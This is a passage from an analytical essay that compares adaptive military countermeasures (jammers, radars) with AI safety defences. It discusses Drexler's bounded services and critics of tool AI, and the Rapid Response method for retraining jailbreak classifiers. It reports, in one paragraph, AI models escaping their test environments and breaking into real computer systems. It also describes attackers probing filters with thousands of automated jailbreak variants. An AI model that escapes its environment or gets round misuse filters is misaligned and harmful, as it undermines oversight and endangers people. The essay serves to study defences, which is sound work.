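The Arctic case also depends on telling real threats from false ones, which is the ability that is hardest to establish. Vedula and colleagues suggest that a cognitive system could do this by observing how threats respond to attempted countermeasures. But in this crisis an opponent would be sending false signals to deceive, and there may be little training data from the region. Jamming a Russian radar to see what it does could also escalate a confrontation that both governments are trying to contain.

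The case for rapid file updates in Kaliningrad relies on less ambitious technology than cognitive systems. Updating files in minutes instead of days would provide much of the same benefit against a radar that changes one setting and then leaves it alone. Cognitive systems would add the most against radars that keep changing during the battle.

### One task at a time

Learning systems in this field work on problems that people have already narrowed down. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a system to place a group of radars so that they cover as much of an area as possible despite enemy jammers. In simulation, its placements achieved about the same coverage as those from older search methods, and it found them roughly 7,000 times faster.

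The researchers had to simplify the problem before the system could learn it. They noticed that radars along two edges of the permitted area provided most of the coverage, so they let the system consider only those edges. They also removed from training the half of the map where the radars could detect nearly everything anyway. These choices were sensible for that map, but a different coastline or a new kind of jammer might require people to make different ones.

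Cai and colleagues' system can't choose a frequency, and Liu and colleagues' radar can't move. BLADE's jammer could learn to block a new radio link, but it couldn't stop a bomb triggered through a command wire or a drone controlled through an optical fibre. When an enemy stops using radio, people have to recognize that the task has changed and find a different kind of defence.

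## What the military record implies for AI defences

The learning jammers and radars tested so far adapt within one task, and people choose that task. Writers on AI disagree about whether this division of labour can last once AI systems become much more capable and their opponents use AI too.

### Drexler's services and their critics

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, could together do whatever a general agent could do. A general agent is a single system that pursues open-ended goals across many kinds of task. In Drexler's scheme, services develop and upgrade other services rather than rewriting themselves, and people choose the goals.

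His example is a fleet of self-driving cars. Every car sends its experience to a central pool, and developers use it to train a new version that goes out to every car. A thousand cars collect as much experience in a day as one car would in almost three years, and the cost of training is spread across the fleet. The American laboratory at Eglin does much the same when it turns one squadron's recording into a file for everyone.

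Drexler expects AI systems to control fast tactical tasks, such as missile guidance and financial trading, without people approving every action. People would keep the slower, higher-stakes strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. For instance, American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for immediate strikes. Drexler thinks surprises will rarely require an instant change of strategy. He also accepts that someone will probably build general agents unless others prevent it, and that advanced AI services would make such agents easier to build.

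The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly, and a system that picks up new tasks as quickly as a person wouldn't need retraining. Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process wherever they slow it down.

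Delay is central to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its speed. Branwen adds that agents learn better because they can choose what to observe and try. An agent can also imitate a passive tool by doing nothing, so it should perform at least as well, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the related argument that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that.

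These critics argue mainly from efficiency and competition. Applied to defence against an adaptive opponent, their points give the following argument:

1. The opponent will keep changing its methods until a fixed defence stops working.
2. Updates that people make from outside will arrive too late.
3. A system that adapts on its own will respond faster and at least as well.
4. That system has to be a general agent, because the opponent can change the kind of attack as well as its details.

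If all four premises hold, anyone who faces a capable opponent will eventually have to give the job to an autonomous agent.

### The argument against the military cases

Fixed defences became outdated in most of these contests. Germany's Metox receiver was useless against the radar that British aircraft began to carry about five months later, and within months Russian drones were using frequencies that Ukraine's 900-megahertz jammers didn't cover. Some fixed defences lasted longer, because opponents sometimes lack the skill, the parts or the need to change. Acorn, a jammer that the US Navy expected to last six months in Afghanistan, was still useful after five years because the bomb makers kept using the same trigger. Israel's defences against the Styx missile worked throughout the 1973 war.

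Whether human updates arrive too late depends on how fast the opponent changes and what causes the delay. RAND's finding that no laboratory can keep up with the most adaptable radars supports the critics who say updates come too late. But other delays had little to do with slow human thinking. The German navy learned of a captured British radar six months late, and the unit at Red Flag didn't load a file that was ready overnight.

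Branwen's arithmetic applies to these cases too. An emergency update for a fighter takes about two weeks, including at least two days to load the files. Even if an AI agent did all the other steps instantly, the update would arrive at most about seven times as fast. To gain more, the Air Force would have to change how it loads files, which its in-flight trials showed it could do without an agent.

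It is much less clear that a system adapting on its own would respond at least as well. DARPA's experimental jammer reportedly countered changing radio links in minutes. But false evidence, such as the German decoy beams of 1940, could also mislead a learning system, and the system would act on its mistakes faster than people do. An enemy who changes or deceives also keeps useful data scarce, so Branwen's condition that there be enough data may not be met in the contests where defenders most want an agent.

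Autonomous systems can also choose harmful means of reaching an objective. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that AI models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, got out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. Some broke into real computer systems while pursuing an objective. A defensive system with similar freedom could do the same, although these models weren't defending anything.

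The critics have a stronger case when the opponent changes the kind of attack, as drone pilots did when they switched to optical fibre. Ukrainian soldiers responded with nets and shotguns, and work on improving jammers would not have led to either. Ngo's doubts about combining narrow tools also fit the early years in Iraq, when the Marines' jammers interfered with the Army's.

Drexler answers that coordination can itself be a service. Ngo doubts that this would be much safer, because a system that directs many others through long and complex plans would have much in common with the general agent Drexler hopes to avoid. The military cases can't settle that point, since the coordinators were people. They do show that a defence needs general understanding somewhere, though it can be outside the device and can sometimes work more slowly than the device does. Iraqi bombers took more than a year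 to move most of their bombs away from radio, and Russian fibre-guided drones became a serious problem about nine months after the first report of one.

### Adapting quickly and adapting broadly

People can update a narrow tool themselves, use AI to speed up steps such as analysis and testing while keeping control of the process, or use a system that directs its own adaptation. The formula for the protected share of time shows roughly when the choice among these three matters.

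Suppose people need 14 days for an update. With AI doing most of the analysis, writing and testing, the same update takes three days, two of which are spent loading it. An autonomous system needs one minute.

| Time between enemy changes | People alone | People with AI help | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 77% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 days | 0% | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 98% |

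Defenders can get most of the possible gain from AI help, without giving up control, when the enemy changes every 60 days. Only the autonomous system is useful against an enemy who changes every hour.

These figures assume that every update works. If the autonomous system gets only 70% of its changes right, and each mistake leaves it exposed until the next enemy change, its share falls to about 70%. It would then do worse against the 60-day enemy than people working alone would. Human updates fail too, but people have two weeks to catch a mistake.

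The table also doesn't show how broad the adaptation has to be. Enemies who change within seconds usually change details, such as a frequency or a pulse interval. The simulated autonomous radar could learn to avoid a jammer in about two seconds because it had only 81 combinations to choose from.

Branwen's chess example has the same limitation. Strong players once improved a chess program's results by choosing among its suggested moves, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games between such teams. This is good evidence for taking people out of a fast contest with fixed rules, but it doesn't show that the program needs to be general, because a chess program can only play chess. Drexler would count chess among the tactical tasks that AI should control.

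The two sides therefore disagree most about contests in which an opponent invents new kinds of attack faster than people can respond. The wars from 1940 to 2026 offer no clear example. The steeper missile dives that Russian crews began using in 2025 were a change to an existing kind of attack rather than a new kind.

### Easier updates and cheaper attacks

AI companies that run a model on their own servers have one large advantage over armed forces: they can change its defences for every user at once, as SpaceX did when it cut off Russian terminals. Nobody has to fetch a file from a classified network or take an aircraft out of service. The advantage disappears for models that people have downloaded, because a user who wants to misuse one can refuse the update.

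Testing is also easier for a company than for an air force, which may learn that a file it sent out is faulty when it loses an aircraft. A company can try a new filter on a small share of its traffic and compare the results with the old filter's, as in Morse and Kimball's continuous trials. If the new filter blocks too many harmless requests, engineers can restore the old one in minutes.

Attacks on a hosted AI model are easier to record than attacks on armed forces, but successful ones are harder to identify. Every attempt to misuse the model passes through the company's servers, whereas many fighter aircraft can't record the signals they encounter. But a bomb that gets past a jammer explodes, and a pilot who survives a missile attack wants to report it, while a person who gets dangerous instructions from an AI model has every reason to keep quiet. The analysts in Baghdad knew least about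 the triggers that the jammers blocked. An AI company may have the reverse problem, with many records of failed attacks and few of successful ones.

Attackers can also probe an AI model with far less effort and risk. An Iraqi bomber who wanted to test a jammer had to put a bomb by the road and risk capture. Someone probing a model needs only an account, gets an answer within seconds and can have software try thousands of variations. If each variation has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 5,000 give more than 99%. Companies can make probing harder by closing suspicious accounts, unless attackers can easily open new ones.

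The number of attackers also matters more than it did in Iraq. An insurgent cell that found a gap in the local jammers gained nothing elsewhere if units there had different equipment. But everyone who uses a popular AI model faces the same filter, so if one person finds a way through and publishes it, others can use it against every copy until the company responds. Central control does let the company fix every copy at once.

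The value of blocking an attacker depends on what the attacker can use instead, as it did when bombers went back to wires and drone pilots turned to fibre-optic cable. A person blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model or a downloaded one. The filter still achieves something if the substitute is much less capable, but it only delays the attacker briefly if the substitute is just as good. A single company has little influence over how good the substitutes are.

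### Filters that companies retrain

Misuse filters are a useful test because they are narrow, face determined opponents and depend on outside updates. A misuse filter, or classifier, is a separate AI model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Attackers try to disguise forbidden requests as harmless ones.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed relying less on filters meant to withstand every attack and more on fast repair. They had reason to doubt permanent solutions, because attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release and research on protecting image-recognition systems had made little progress in a decade.

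Their method starts with a single successful example of each kind of attack. For each kind, a language model describes how the example works and writes about 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. Engineers then retrain the filter on these examples and harmless requests. American scientists did something similar when they built the bombs that insurgents might make next.

Peng and colleagues tested five versions of this approach with six kinds of attack on three language models. The best version, which retrained the filter, cut the success rate of the original kinds of attack by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of altered variants, which the filter hadn't seen, by 93.6%. If half of all attempts succeeded beforehand, about one in 500 of the original kind would still get through, and about one in 31 of the altered kind.

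That difference matters against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a one in 31 chance of success, fifty independent attempts give about an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, but a filter that blocks most attempts may still let most attackers through eventually.

Another version used text patterns written to match the attacks, much as a threat library has a range of values for each measurement. The patterns worked well against the original attacks, but when the attacks changed, they lost more of their effectiveness than the retrained filter did. Generating more examples made a large difference, while using a more capable model to write them brought only modest gains. This is encouraging for defenders, who can usually generate more examples.

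A filter can let few attacks through by blocking almost everything, but it then raises many false alarms, as an overly wide library entry does. The researchers therefore set the retrained filter's threshold so that it would refuse about as many requests as before, and found only a small increase in refusals of harmless ones. They note that this result may make the filter look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless requests used for testing came from the same collection as those used in training.

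The experiment tested building a fix much more thoroughly than detecting an attack. Peng and colleagues gave the defenders one successful example of each kind of attack and assumed someone could recognize harmful answers after the model had sent them. They also prepared the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker studied the new filter and responded to it. Their results therefore don't include a full turnaround time.

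Suppose attackers find a new method every seven days and retraining takes one day. If the company notices each method after one day, its filter works 71% of the time. If it takes five days to notice, the share falls to 14%. In the slower case, halving the retraining time would add seven percentage points, while noticing four days sooner would add 57.

By late 2026 at least one leading company had decided that its misuse classifiers needed more than routine updating. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable systems, until it could improve the classifiers. Johnson quotes him as saying they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also delayed giving its own staff full use of one model while it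 tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

This admission is significant because Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing its models. But Amodei was describing the quality of the filters, not how quickly Anthropic can update them. A company could retrain a filter every day and still find it inadequate for a new model, because a successful attack does more harm when the model is more capable. The pause is therefore stronger evidence that the defence fell short of what Anthropic wanted than that attackers were changing too fast.

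It also shows an option that armed forces seldom have. An air force can't stop an enemy from switching on a new radar, but an AI company can keep a new model off the market until the filter is ready. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued two months earlier for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Slower growth would give defenders more time to prepare for each change, even if they updated their defences no faster than before. The benefit is smaller if attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere.

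Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to what its employees have. If these evaluators publish their findings, they could play a role similar to that of the Pentagon's test office for the F-35. The most useful figures would be how long a new attack goes undiscovered after it first succeeds, and how long it then takes to produce a working fix.

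### How far the comparison goes

Drexler's side can point out that pooled experience and central updates worked well when armed forces managed to use them, and that many of the worst delays came from missed messages, scarce equipment and late production. AI could shorten several of these delays without becoming a general agent. Drexler also argues that defenders could give their security systems far more resources than any attacker has. The wars offer less support for that, since American forces had an enormous advantage in resources in Afghanistan and the average enemy bomb there became no less effective.

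The critics' best argument is that in these cases, when the enemy changed the kind of attack, people did the general thinking that the equipment couldn't do, and their opponents were people too. If AI systems begin to invent new kinds of attack within hours, human judgement may hold a defence back, as it came to hold back chess programs. The defender would then have to let an AI system choose new defences or accept long periods of exposure. Drexler expects such surprises to be rare, but past wars between human organizations are poor evidence for that forecast.

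The military record is equally poor evidence that an autonomous agent would do better, because no armed force has put a general autonomous agent in charge of its countermeasures. A comparison would need cases, including failures, in which such agents faced deceptive opponents. Even an agent's success against an enemy would not show that its owners could correct or stop it.

Average success rates may also be the wrong standard for some AI defences. American forces could reasonably count it as progress when insurgents in Iraq needed more bombs to kill each American. But Amodei lists help with building biological weapons among the misuses that safeguards must prevent, and a filter that stopped 99% of those attempts could still let through one that led to disaster.
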